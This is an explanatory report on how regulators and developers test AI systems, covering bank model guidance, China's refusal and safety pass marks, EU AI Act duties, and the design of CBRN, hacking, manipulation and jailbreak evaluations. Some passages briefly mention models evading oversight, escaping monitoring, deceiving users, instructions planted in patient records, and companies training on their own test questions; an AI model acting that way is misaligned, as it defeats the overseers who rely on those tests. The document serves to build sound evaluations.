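On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011. The new guidance describes three kinds of evidence that a model is valid. For a model that predicts loan defaults, a bank would first examine whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense. It would then compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and keep monitoring the model in case customers or the economy change. Reviewers need enough independence to criticise the model and enough influence to get it changed.

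The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time.

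In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with an executive order. In it, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences, the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight. A simple program that can make payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A frontier developer's capability tests can't determine this classification, because the same model could do either job.

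Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that the framework creates no enforceable requirements but suggests that banks record what a system may do, what data it may use and when a person must step in, and that they monitor rare, harmful errors as well as average performance. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have issued their own examination questions and risk tiers through their umbrella group. Examiners may therefore ask a state bank and a national bank different questions about the same product.

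Banks can use the older methods for generative AI, but they need to adapt how they compare predictions with outcomes. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, which shows whether a prediction was right. A chatbot's explanation of a mortgage has no such outcome, so the bank has to decide what counts as an error and have people grade a sample of answers.

### China's fixed questions and pass marks

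Chinese regulators specify many of the numbers that the EU and US leave to companies. The current standard is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the filing system for generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

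The standard lists 31 types of risk. They range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to discrimination, breaches of privacy, and inaccurate content in services such as medical information. Companies write their own test questions, update them at least monthly, and draw random samples for three tests:

| Test | Minimum questions written | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
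| **Safety of answers** | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| **Questions the model should refuse** | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| **Questions the model should answer** | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% mark is in the main requirements, while the other numbers come from an appendix of reference methods. The last test is sensible because it stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender and health.

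Fixed numbers make a filing easy to check. An official can count the questions, see whether the score passes and compare it with another company's. The comparison is approximate because each company writes its own questions, so a model that scores 91% on difficult questions may be safer than one that scores 96% on easy ones.

Companies can also train a model on the questions used to assess it. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a good way to fix known problems, but if the official assessment uses the same questions, a higher score may show only that the model has learned those answers. Neither the section on training nor the instructions for writing test questions requires companies to keep the training and assessment questions separate. A company could solve this by withholding some test questions from its training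 staff, and a regulator could solve it by adding secret questions of its own.

An overall pass mark can also hide complete failure on one subject. A company needs only 20 questions on grossly inaccurate content in medical and other sensitive services. If the bank has 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and the model could fail all ten and lose only one percentage point. The standard separately requires medical and financial services to have protections suited to their risks, but a hospital would learn very little about medical accuracy from an overall score of 90%.

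### Who has to test what

Three organisations may share responsibility for one product: the developer of the general model, the firm that builds the product on it, and the hospital or bank that uses it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a firm that gives a general model a high-risk purpose becomes the "provider" of the high-risk system and has to meet Articles 9 to 15. It can't transfer those duties to the developer by citing a system card. The hospital or bank is the "deployer" and must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

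Under Article 53, the developer must give the firm technical documentation that helps it understand what the model can and cannot do, and must publish a summary of the training data. The firm has to document what it controls, including any data it used for fine-tuning and the documents that the system looks up. As Paul and Nandy point out, it doesn't have to document all the data used to train the general model.

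The Act requires this technical documentation to cover, among other things, the model's intended tasks, its input formats and information about its data, but not test results. A firm that needs test results should ask for them in its contract, along with the exact version tested, how refusals were treated, known failures and advance notice of changes. These terms can go in the written agreement that Article 25 requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers.

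Banks face the same problem with vendors, who may keep their code, data and methods secret. The Federal Reserve says banks should still understand a vendor's model, have it validated and monitor its results. The details may change because the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include a September proposal for new guidance on vendor risk.

Firms shouldn't rely on an online questionnaire to determine their role. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found that these tools' reports often fail to establish the user's role. A firm that wrongly thinks it is only a deployer may not run the tests required of providers.

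### A tool that summarises patient records

Suppose a firm uses a general model to summarise patients' records for hospital doctors before appointments. In the EU, the tool would probably count as a medical device that needs outside assessment, because doctors would use the summaries to decide on treatment. The high-risk rules would then apply from August 2028. In the US, the tool might avoid device review if it only helps doctors find information and links every statement to the original record. It would be less likely to avoid review if it also suggested a diagnosis.

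The firm has the model developer's test results. The table shows what it can take from them and what it still has to test.

| Developer's result | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Add-on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High score on medical exam questions** | The model knows a lot of medicine | Whether it picks out the important facts in a disorganised record | Doctors list the essential facts in real records, and testers count what the summaries omit or invent |
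| **Good recall from long documents** | The model can find a clearly stated fact | Whether it copes with scans, abbreviations and notes that contradict each other | Score each of these kinds of record separately |
| **Low average error rate** | Errors are rare in the developer's cases | Whether they are more common for some patients | Test enough records from children, older people and patients with rare diseases |
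| **Resistance to jailbreaks** | The model usually refuses harmful requests from users | Whether instructions hidden in a record can change the summary | Plant such instructions in test records |
| **Results on hacking and biological weapons** | How far the model could contribute to a disaster | Everything about the quality of summaries | None, since the firm has no reason to repeat these tests |

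The firm should count omissions and inventions separately, because a doctor can catch an invented illness by following its link to the record, but the summary has no link for an allergy it leaves out. The doctors who list the essential facts should do so before they see the summary, or they may overlook the same things the model did.

Detecting rare errors requires large samples. Suppose the firm tests 300 records of patients with serious allergies, and the summaries mention the allergy every time. If the true rate of omission is *p*, the chance of seeing no omissions in *n* records is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 records. The firm can therefore be reasonably confident only that the tool omits fewer than one allergy in 100. To show that it omits fewer than one in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 records without an error. Results for small subgroups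 are even less certain. If only 15 of the 300 patients are children, a perfect result for them is compatible with an omission rate of up to 18%.

None of the developer's results show whether doctors notice the mistakes. To find out, the firm could give some doctors the record alone and others the record with a summary, allow both groups ten minutes, and remove important facts from some of the summaries. If the tool normally omits an important fact in 2% of cases and doctors catch half of these omissions, doctors using it will miss the fact in 1% of cases. That would be an improvement if doctors without the tool miss such facts in 3% of cases, but harmful if they miss them in only 0.5%, so a hospital can't judge the tool by its accuracy alone.

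The firm should decide before testing which results would stop the release. It might allow no missed allergies in 300 records. If the tool misses one and the firm fixes the tool, the next test needs 300 new records, because passing on the old ones would show only that the firm fixed a known problem. When the model's developer replaces the old version, the firm can keep one set of records to compare the two versions, but it also needs new records that neither its engineers nor the model have seen.

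## Map the requirements onto one set of tests

The frontier laws cover many of the same dangers in different words. A developer can find the overlap with a requirements map, a table that links each legal requirement to the claim the developer must support and to the test or record that supports it. A test whose result serves several laws is a core test. The check for missed allergies in a hospital's summarising tool is an add-on test.

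### Building the map

The team first lists the ways its model could do serious harm and gives each one a row. It then works through the laws in five steps:

1. Split each law into single requirements. One passage of the Illinois General Assembly's act tells large developers to summarise their risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks, all in a machine-readable format. That makes five requirements, four about content and one about format.
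2. Write the claim that each requirement needs supported, in a form that could turn out to be false. "We take cyber risk seriously" is no use because no test could contradict it. "The model cannot take over a defended company network without human help" is a proper claim.
3. Name the evidence that would support the claim and the evidence that would refute it. One complete takeover in a realistic exercise would refute the network claim. Repeated failure would support it, provided the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. Some requirements, such as describing the role of outside evaluators, need only a record.
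4. Merge requirements that share evidence, whatever words they use. The Code's "loss of control" and the states' "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" can share a test of whether a model escapes monitoring. "Cyber offence" and "cyberattack" sound closer, but they overlap only in part, because the states leave out attacks that a human directs.
5. Mark the remaining tests as add-ons and note which law needs each one, so that the team knows what to review when that law changes.

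A core test has to meet the strictest standard among the laws it covers. For elicitation, that is usually the Code's standard, since the state laws don't set one.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general. It uses eight fixed dimensions, including safety, fairness and human oversight, and adds tests for particular uses. An educational tool, for example, might need a test of whether it gives in to a student who insists on a wrong answer. Raza and colleagues have not yet validated the framework in real deployments, but a requirements map can use their rule of marking a dimension "not applicable" instead of scoring it zero when no suitable test exists. The map also needs to distinguish a law that doesn't apply from a risk that does apply but that nobody knows how to test,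 because an empty cell could mean either.

### Why the rows are risks

A table with one row for each clause of each law leaves out any risk that no clause mentions. It does include every requirement in the statute, and a lawyer can check it against the text in an afternoon.

A developer that stays out of the EU and works through California's SB 53 clause by clause will list cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not attacks in which a criminal gang directs the model step by step, although the gang could do just as much damage. A team that starts from the harm will list both and find that no state law requires a test for the second. The team then has to decide whether to run one anyway, and someone has to defend that decision.

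Developers can also satisfy many clauses with written descriptions alone. A team could complete its table by writing a paragraph on each of the ten subjects of SB 53's framework, without planning any test that the model might fail.

A table of clauses also goes out of date quickly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the whole article that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed in December 2025. A developer with a row for each clause of the first version would have had to start again, even though the ways a model can hurt people had not changed.

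Starting from risks also suits the documents that safety teams already have. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies, and every policy in METR's original 2024 study used thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The team can then check its list of risks against the laws. If a requirement fits no row, either it concerns only paperwork or the team has missed a risk.

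### Three ways to organise the work

A developer could apply the strictest rule everywhere, so that staff don't need to know which law covers which model. For deadlines, this takes little extra work, because a company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours can tell California at the same time.

For other duties, it is often unclear which rule is strictest. The EU requires more detail but keeps most of it confidential, while the states require less and publish it. Combining the two would mean publishing everything, including details that could help an attacker. If a developer promises in its published framework to do for every model what only the EU requires, California could also fine it for a lapse, even though the EU requirement doesn't apply there.

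At the other extreme, a developer could run a separate programme for each law. Each team gets to know its own regulator, and a change in one law doesn't affect the other programmes. But the teams repeat each other's work and may contradict each other. For example, AISI measured quite different success rates for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview in its network exercise. If a developer's EU team had tested the later version and its California team the earlier one, both reports would have been accurate, but people who read both would not have known which one the company believed.

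The third design, a core set of tests with add-ons, avoids most of the repetition, but a flaw in one core test weakens several filings. If the AI Office finds that the testers put too little effort into elicitation, the same weak result will already be in three public state reports.

A shared core with add-ons takes slightly more work than separate programmes when one regulator changes its testing requirements, but it saves far more work overall. Suppose that for each release the shared tests take 100 staff days, the EU's extra tests take 30, and each of four filings takes 10. A core with add-ons needs 170 days. Separate programmes need 470, because four teams each run the shared tests. Now suppose the AI Office demands better elicitation, which takes another 40 days. Both designs need that work once, but the developer with shared tests must also revise its three state filings, at perhaps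 three days each. Separate programmes therefore save nine days per change, so it would take more than 30 such changes in one release to offset the 300 days that sharing tests saves. The strictest-rule design does worst when one regulator asks for something new. If New York adds a report that takes five days to write, a developer that gives every regulator the same package spends 20 days writing four of them.

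*AI Audits*, a 2025 memo, recommends a "superset" programme, with one dossier for each release based on the EU's Model Report and extra material for the states. This is close to a core with add-ons, and the add-ons should be easy to detach because state requirements can change. The memo took its state requirements from bills then pending in Illinois and Michigan, which gave developers 90 days to publish an audit report, but Illinois later passed SB 315 instead, which gives them 30 days.

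New York's first law was also a poor foundation, because Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and the final version replaced this criterion with California's definition. A company that rebuilt its programme to fit the original law in January would have had to rebuild it again in April.

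More changes are likely. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's new office can add reporting duties, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that the office's parent department may seek a leading role in AI, as it did in cybersecurity. These powers mostly affect who must file and what they must include, so a developer whose core tests are sound can expect to change them less often than its add-ons and paperwork.

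### A row that merges: hacking

Take the risk that a model breaks into company networks. The row needs two claims because the laws divide the subject differently:

- The model cannot take over a network with ordinary defences without human help. All four laws need evidence on this.
- The model does not make a moderately skilled human attacker much more successful. Only the EU needs evidence on this.

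As a core test of the first claim, the developer has the model attempt an exercise like AISI's 20 times, alone. The developer decides beforehand that even one complete takeover will delay release until the model has stronger safeguards. As an add-on test of the second claim, the developer gives two groups of security students a similar network and lets only one group use the model.

Suppose the model fails all 20 attempts. The core result then goes into these filings:

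| Filing | What it takes from the core test | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| **EU Model Report** | Full results, elicitation and scoring methods, and at least five random samples | The students' results, a safety margin, and the reasons why the risk is acceptable |
| **California transparency report** | A public summary of the assessment and its result | An argument about mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the role of outside evaluators |
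| **New York transparency report** | The same summary | Nothing further in the report, but the framework must explain "in detail" how the developer set its threshold |
| **Illinois transparency report** | The same summary in machine-readable form | From 2028, access for the auditor to the underlying records |
| **Internal-use summaries for the three states** | The result for the version that employees use | The risks that arise inside the company, including evasion of oversight |

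*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a national standard in practice. Both descriptions fit this row because one test serves all three states, but the developer still has to prepare different filings.

Twenty failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, by the same calculation as for the missed allergies. Stating in a public report that the model "cannot" take over a network would therefore go beyond what the test established, and could breach the state laws' ban on misleading statements. It is safer to report the 20 failures and the 14% upper limit.

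For the state filings, the developer also has to explain what the exercise's results imply about a larger attack, or test part of one. Taking over a single company's network would rarely cause $1 billion in damage, but a break-in at a software supplier could spread to thousands of its customers in one incident. An EU official would probably ask about the larger attack too.

The developer also has to decide how to describe the test in its published framework. If it promises 20 attempts at a named exercise, it has to run exactly that, even after models can finish the exercise every time. Replacing the exercise might count as a material modification, which the developer would have to publish and justify within 30 days. It would be better to promise a realistic network exercise that the previous model did not complete reliably, with enough attempts to detect a success rate of 15%. The developer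 can then change the exercise without changing the framework, and an auditor can still check whether the developer kept its promise.

### A row that stays separate: harmful manipulation

METR lists harmful manipulation as a target of the EU rules alone. A model could spread false beliefs among voters, encourage a vulnerable user to cut off friends and family, or talk people out of their savings. The claim is that the model can't do such things much more effectively than existing means can.

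To test this, researchers could ask people about a political issue, have some discuss it with the model and others read a leaflet, then repeat the questions that day and a month later. A much larger and longer-lasting shift in views among those who talked to the model would refute the claim.

A team under pressure may fill the row with a test it already has, such as one that counts how often the model refuses to write propaganda. That is a safeguard test, and it doesn't measure how persuasive the model is when it complies. The row would look complete, but the AI Office would receive a number that has little to do with the claim.

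Fraud is the part of the row that can share a test. The states count "theft by false pretense", which is roughly fraud, if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight. A test of whether a model working alone can persuade people to send it money is therefore relevant to both the EU's list and the states'. The state statutes don't define a "single incident", so it is unclear whether the losses of 100,000 victims of one campaign would count together. A careful developer would split the row, treat fraud as a core test, and leave political and personal manipulation as add-ons for the EU.

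If the developer leaves the EU, the row stays in the map with no law attached. The developer would then have to decide whether the study is worth its cost.

### Reusing the EU's reports elsewhere

If the EU's requirements are the broadest, other governments could perhaps use the reports that developers write for it. Christoph (2026) argues for this on economic grounds in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*. Developers who sell in Europe have to prepare the evaluations and documents anyway. If other regulators can read and accept them, following the EU's approach everywhere becomes cheaper than preparing a different package for each country, so the approach spreads without other countries having to adopt EU law.

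For this to work, Christoph says, every Model Report needs a standard summary of its evaluations. It would give the model version, how much access the evaluators had, their elicitation methods and statistical tests, and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evidence met its own threshold without ordering the same tests again. Developers could still use different methods, because only the reporting format would be standardized. Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish the format before enforcement began in August 2026.

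The hacking row supports much of this argument, since the EU and the three states share the same core test. But the summary needs two more fields to be useful in all four places. One would record human involvement, because a reader in California can't tell from "cyber offence" in a list of hazards whether a human directed the attack, which determines whether the state's definition covers it. The other would record what the comparison group in a weapons test could do without an AI model, because the states exclude information available elsewhere.

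Timing is a harder problem because the Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, but the states' internal-use summaries can fall due earlier. If a company uses a model internally for six months before selling it, the company may have no Model Report to reuse for the first two summaries. If it never sells the model in Europe, it may never have a Model Report to reuse.

Some requirements differ too much in scope for one report to meet them all, whatever its format. An EU report on weapons and loss of control would cover hardly any of the 31 types of risk in China's standard. Christoph accepts that countries that want to build their own AI may prefer domestic rules even at a higher cost. His argument is strongest for countries that mainly import AI and have no testing regime of their own.

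A developer can reuse its EU evidence in Illinois, but it still has to make state filings, because the Illinois law, SB 315, allows only federal rules to substitute for its own. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as meeting one of the bill's duties if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's Code.

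### Pruning the map

Maps tend to grow because adding a test after an incident is easier than defending the removal of one. The EU law principle of proportionality, which requires a regulator's measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced, offers a way to decide which tests can be removed. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to model evaluations. The article appeared in *Science*, and its contributors include EU officials and researchers from RAND, METR and other organisations. The European Commission stresses in *New paper in Science* (2026) that they wrote in a personal capacity.

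A test is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues look for four qualities: the test resembles real conditions, it can detect meaningful differences in ability, it addresses the risk in question, and the evaluators follow sound measurement practice. A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative with less burden. Burden includes money, computing, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. A test is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh what it reveals.

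Mougan and colleagues compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval points the model to the section of code where the testers have planted a flaw, which makes the test cheap and easy. BountyBench is closer to the work of real security experts but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. Each test provides a level of information that the other two can't provide more cheaply, so any of the three can be necessary, and the choice depends on balancing information against cost. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the cheap test and moving to a harder one if the model does well.

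The burden rankings don't include prices, so suppose a test with hints, like HonestCyberEval, costs $20,000 and a realistic one, like CyberGym, costs $200,000. If a model clearly fails the test with hints, the realistic test is unnecessary, because a model that can't exploit a flaw when shown where it is is very unlikely to find one unaided. If *q* is the chance of a clear failure, starting with the cheaper test costs $20,000 + (1 − *q*) × $200,000 on average. This is less than the cost of running only the realistic test if *q* is more than 10%, and not otherwise.

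For a small model with a 60% chance of failing, the two-step plan costs $100,000 on average, half the price of going straight to the realistic test. For a frontier model that is almost certain to pass, it costs nearly $220,000, and the first $20,000 buys no information. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that leading developers' models are almost certain to pass. Although choosing by price alone would favor the cheap test, these developers should keep the expensive one and drop the cheap one, apart from a few easy tasks to check that the equipment works.

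The size of the realistic test should also balance precision against cost. Suppose the developer will add safeguards if the model exploits at least 60% of the flaws. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 independent tasks and about 6 with 300. If the model scores 20% on the first 100 tasks, the other 200 won't change the decision. If it scores 52%, the other 200 are worth running because 60% is still within the margin of error.

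The principle is of limited use for deciding which tests to cut. It binds EU authorities, not developers, and a developer that applies it to its own tests has an interest in finding them burdensome. Mougan and colleagues give less weight to a burden that the company created itself, so a three-week test isn't disproportionate just because the release date leaves only a week for testing. They also admit that nobody has settled how much information makes a test suitable, or when two tests count as equally informative. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows less advanced methods only if they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk.

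Whether a test is necessary depends on how it compares with other tests of the same risk, so the team can never remove the last test in a row as unnecessary. Even if the study of manipulation is the most expensive item in the map and serves only one regulator, the developer can replace it only with another test of manipulation. Before deleting any test, the team should also check whether a published framework commits the developer to running it.

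### What cheaper paperwork would change

Automation may remove much of the compliance burden even if no requirements are cut. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI systems will do a growing share of compliance work at low cost. They expect AI agents to follow changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, run automated evaluations, draft transparency reports and correspond with regulators. Frazier generally leans towards less regulation of AI and O'Keefe towards more, but both think cheaper compliance would reduce the conflict between safety and innovation.

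Their argument applies to some parts of the map better than others. An agent can split a new statute into requirements, suggest where each one belongs and draft the filings. It can't replace the students in the hacking study or the voters in the persuasion study, because those studies measure what people do. It also can't shorten a fixed period, such as the 20 business days of access that the Code recommends for evaluators.

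In the earlier example, suppose automation cuts each filing from ten staff days to one. The core design then takes 134 days instead of 170, about a fifth less, and separate programmes take 434 instead of 470. The gap between them is still 300 days because it comes from repeated testing. If agents also ran the tests, separate programmes would take far fewer staff days, but their four sets of results could still contradict each other.

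O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", which delay a law until software can do most of the work of complying with it. In their example, a law on exporting the weights of models that help people engineer pathogens would take effect only once a tool could identify such models for $10,000 or less, with no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. The delay would spare small companies the cost of expert evaluations. But they acknowledge that the dangerous models might be developed before the tool exists. That objection seems especially serious for pathogens, since nobody can recall weights that have already spread.

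Companies could also give a compliance system incomplete information or manipulate it into approving them, so O'Keefe and Frazier would deny legal protection to any that did. A developer that can write a 300-page report in an hour may send it to a regulator that needs a month to read it, so they also want regulators to automate some of their own work. Neither side's software would detect a risk that was missing from the map. If the map has no row for criminals who direct the model themselves, an agent will draft four filings that are on time and consistent with each other but omit that risk.

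## Design tests that measure the risk

Each row of the requirements map contains a claim about what a model can't or won't do, and each claim needs a test that could prove it false. Starting from the harm is best, because a test built around a convenient benchmark may measure something else. The team describes how the harm would happen, finds the step where the model would make the most difference, measures that step, and decides in advance which result requires action.

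### From a harm to a test

Suppose an attacker with little training wants to release a toxic chemical and has a 50% chance of getting the materials, an 80% chance of writing a workable plan, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 50% chance of releasing the product. If the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1%. A model that makes every plan workable raises this only to 1.25%, while a model that doubles the success rate in the laboratory raises it to 2%. The team should therefore measure help with laboratory work, even though help with planning is much easier to test.

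The most important step to test depends on the attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that AI mainly gives lone attackers information and help with troubleshooting, but they still lack practical skill. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they pool skills and equipment. If a group already has a good chemist, laboratory work may not be its hardest step, so a test with novices can't show whether the claim holds for that group.

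The threshold should be below the dangerous level, to leave time to add protections. This works only if a model first goes through a stage in which it exceeds the threshold but can't yet cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict how long this stage lasts, and that a model might reach the threshold and the dangerous level at the same time. Testing more often during training makes the developer less likely to miss the stage, but doesn't help if there is no such stage.

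Amazon followed this approach with a model it had not yet released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) divides chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks into stages such as acquiring materials, production and delivery. The researchers asked 527 people with little specialist training to plan an attack. One group used the model from the start, another had only a search engine, and a third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts scored each stage of the plans without knowing who had used the model.

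Under the rule, the model's help counted as material if it raised any of the experts' scores by at least a tenth of the scale and the difference was statistically significant. This had to hold both for people who used the model from the start and for people who revised with it. Only the radiological plans met the rule. Amazon trained the model against the weaknesses it had found and updated its filters, and the model stayed below the thresholds in a follow-up test.

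The study shows why a test should measure the difference a model makes and not only grade its answers. Experts rated the model's instruction as at least equal to an expert teacher's in 69% of the chemical plans, the highest share for any type of weapon. Yet the chemical plans did not improve enough to meet the rule, presumably because people with a search engine could find much of the same material.

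The rule could be stricter. A model that helps a lot with new plans but not with revisions would pass, so a developer might prefer to act on either kind of help. Also, no group spent the second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from the extra day.

### What the public benchmarks cover

Running a trial like Amazon's takes far more work than downloading a public benchmark. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how well six familiar benchmarks cover the EU's Code of Practice. They had a language model sort 194,955 questions into the Code's categories of what a model can do and what it tends to do. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. These shares overlap because one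 question can belong to several categories. The raw counts are even more uneven:

| Category in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| **Hallucination** | 104,640 |
| **Discriminatory bias** | 56,249 |
| **Manipulation, persuasion or deception** | 642 |
| **Offensive hacking** | 31 |
| **CBRN weapons** | 17 |
| **Autonomy** | 5 |
| **Evading human oversight** | 0 |
| **Self-replication or self-improvement** | 0 |
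| **Automated AI research** | 0 |

Even the large numbers are misleading. Prandi and colleagues counted ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement, which added 88,648 exam questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, to the total. When they grouped the categories into the Code's four named risks, harmful manipulation appeared to have 88% coverage because they included hallucination and bias in it. Only a third of 1% of the questions directly concerned manipulation or deception.

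The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks, most of which are older collections of questions about general knowledge, reasoning or bias. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and the specialised, often confidential tests that outside evaluators run.

The sorting may also have missed a few questions. The language model's labels agreed well with experts' hand labels on 597 questions, but a sample of that size would probably include none of the 17 questions on weapons. The check therefore provides little evidence of how well the model recognises rare subjects. The zeros are still believable, since there is no reason for a general knowledge exam to include questions about evading oversight.

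Researchers have since built test sets around the Code's risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 questions and requests from 19 benchmarks under the four risks and tested 18 models. They reworded each item, changed its tone or placed it in a realistic work setting with invented documents, then scored how safely each model responded. When they counted only the worst response to each item, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100.

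Part of that fall comes from taking the worst of five responses. If a model responds safely 90% of the time whatever the wording, the chance that five responses are all safe is 0.9^5, or 59%. The worst case is the right figure for an attacker who can keep rephrasing a request, but it doesn't show that the wording matters. Testers could check that by also repeating the original wording five times.

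This collection mainly measures whether a model refuses or behaves well, not what it could do if its safeguards failed. It also covers loss of control thinly. AI judges graded about 12,000 responses, of which 6,605 concerned manipulation and 550 loss of control. Emmerson and colleagues say their index summarizes the available evidence and doesn't certify compliance. A developer can use it to find candidate tests for a row of the map, but would still need its own capability tests.

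### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that scientific claims and policies can be poorly supported when a benchmark's tasks are only weakly linked to the ability it is said to measure. The review includes a checklist for benchmark developers.

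*Bench-2-CoP* gives two examples of the problem. It found 9,502 questions that seemed to test whether a model can handle images and other media, but most only described such things in words. Another 813 seemed to concern misalignment with human values, but most were philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, which a model could answer correctly while still deceiving its users.

A team can look for validity problems by asking how a model could get a misleading score. A model that remembers published answers might pass without the ability being tested, so the team should try new questions. A capable model might still fail because it refuses or gets the answer format wrong, so the team should read a sample of the failures and repeat the test with a version of the model that seldom refuses.

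Rewording a test request can change what it measures. Emmerson and colleagues had a person compare 96 rewritten requests with the originals. Overall, 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. A small change in a political message can turn propaganda into ordinary campaigning, so manipulation tests need more human review.

Another common weakness is that test material is tidier than real material. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because benchmarks made from charts and images chosen for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. For a safety claim, tidy material matters most when the model does well, because the score may overstate how much the model could help in a real laboratory. A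 model that fails with tidy material is unlikely to do better with real material.

### Elicitation

A valid test can still understate a model's ability if the elicitation is poor. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents 20 sets of records from real laboratories and asked what experiment to run next. The best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, with a 95% interval of 34% to 48%. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it. The score without hints therefore describes an agent working alone, and could understate what it would achieve with a biologist who knows what to ask. A developer worried about both situations should test with and without hints.

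Changing the setting can also have a large effect on safety scores. In Emmerson and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72 out of 100 for safety on the original benchmark items, but 52 on the same requests in realistic work settings. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 86 to 91. A developer that used only the original items would have missed much of DeepSeek's unsafe behaviour.

Developers also differ in how many attempts they allow. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI allowed GPT-5 up to 12 attempts in some hacking tests and that Google allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 46% with 12 attempts and 92% with 50, so readers can't compare scores without knowing the limit. The institute also reports that Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned no elicitation methods for the models they released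 in 2025.

A team can judge whether it has done enough by plotting the score against the effort. Suppose a hacking agent solves 20% of the tasks when allowed one million tokens of text, 30% with two million and 40% with four million. The score is still rising, so 40% isn't the model's limit. The team should continue until extra effort adds little to the score or costs more than a plausible attacker could pay.

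Evaluators can give themselves advantages that most attackers lack. Barnett and Thiergart suggest letting them test a version of the model without safety training and fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access. For harm that a model causes on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to outdo, so they would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that evaluators have done this.

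### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers try 300 jailbreaks and none works. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n* for *n* attempts, or 1% here, by the same rule used for the missed allergies. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate. For small *p*, this is close to e^(−*np*), which equals 5% when *np* is about 3. If one of the 300 had worked, the bound would have been about 1.6%.

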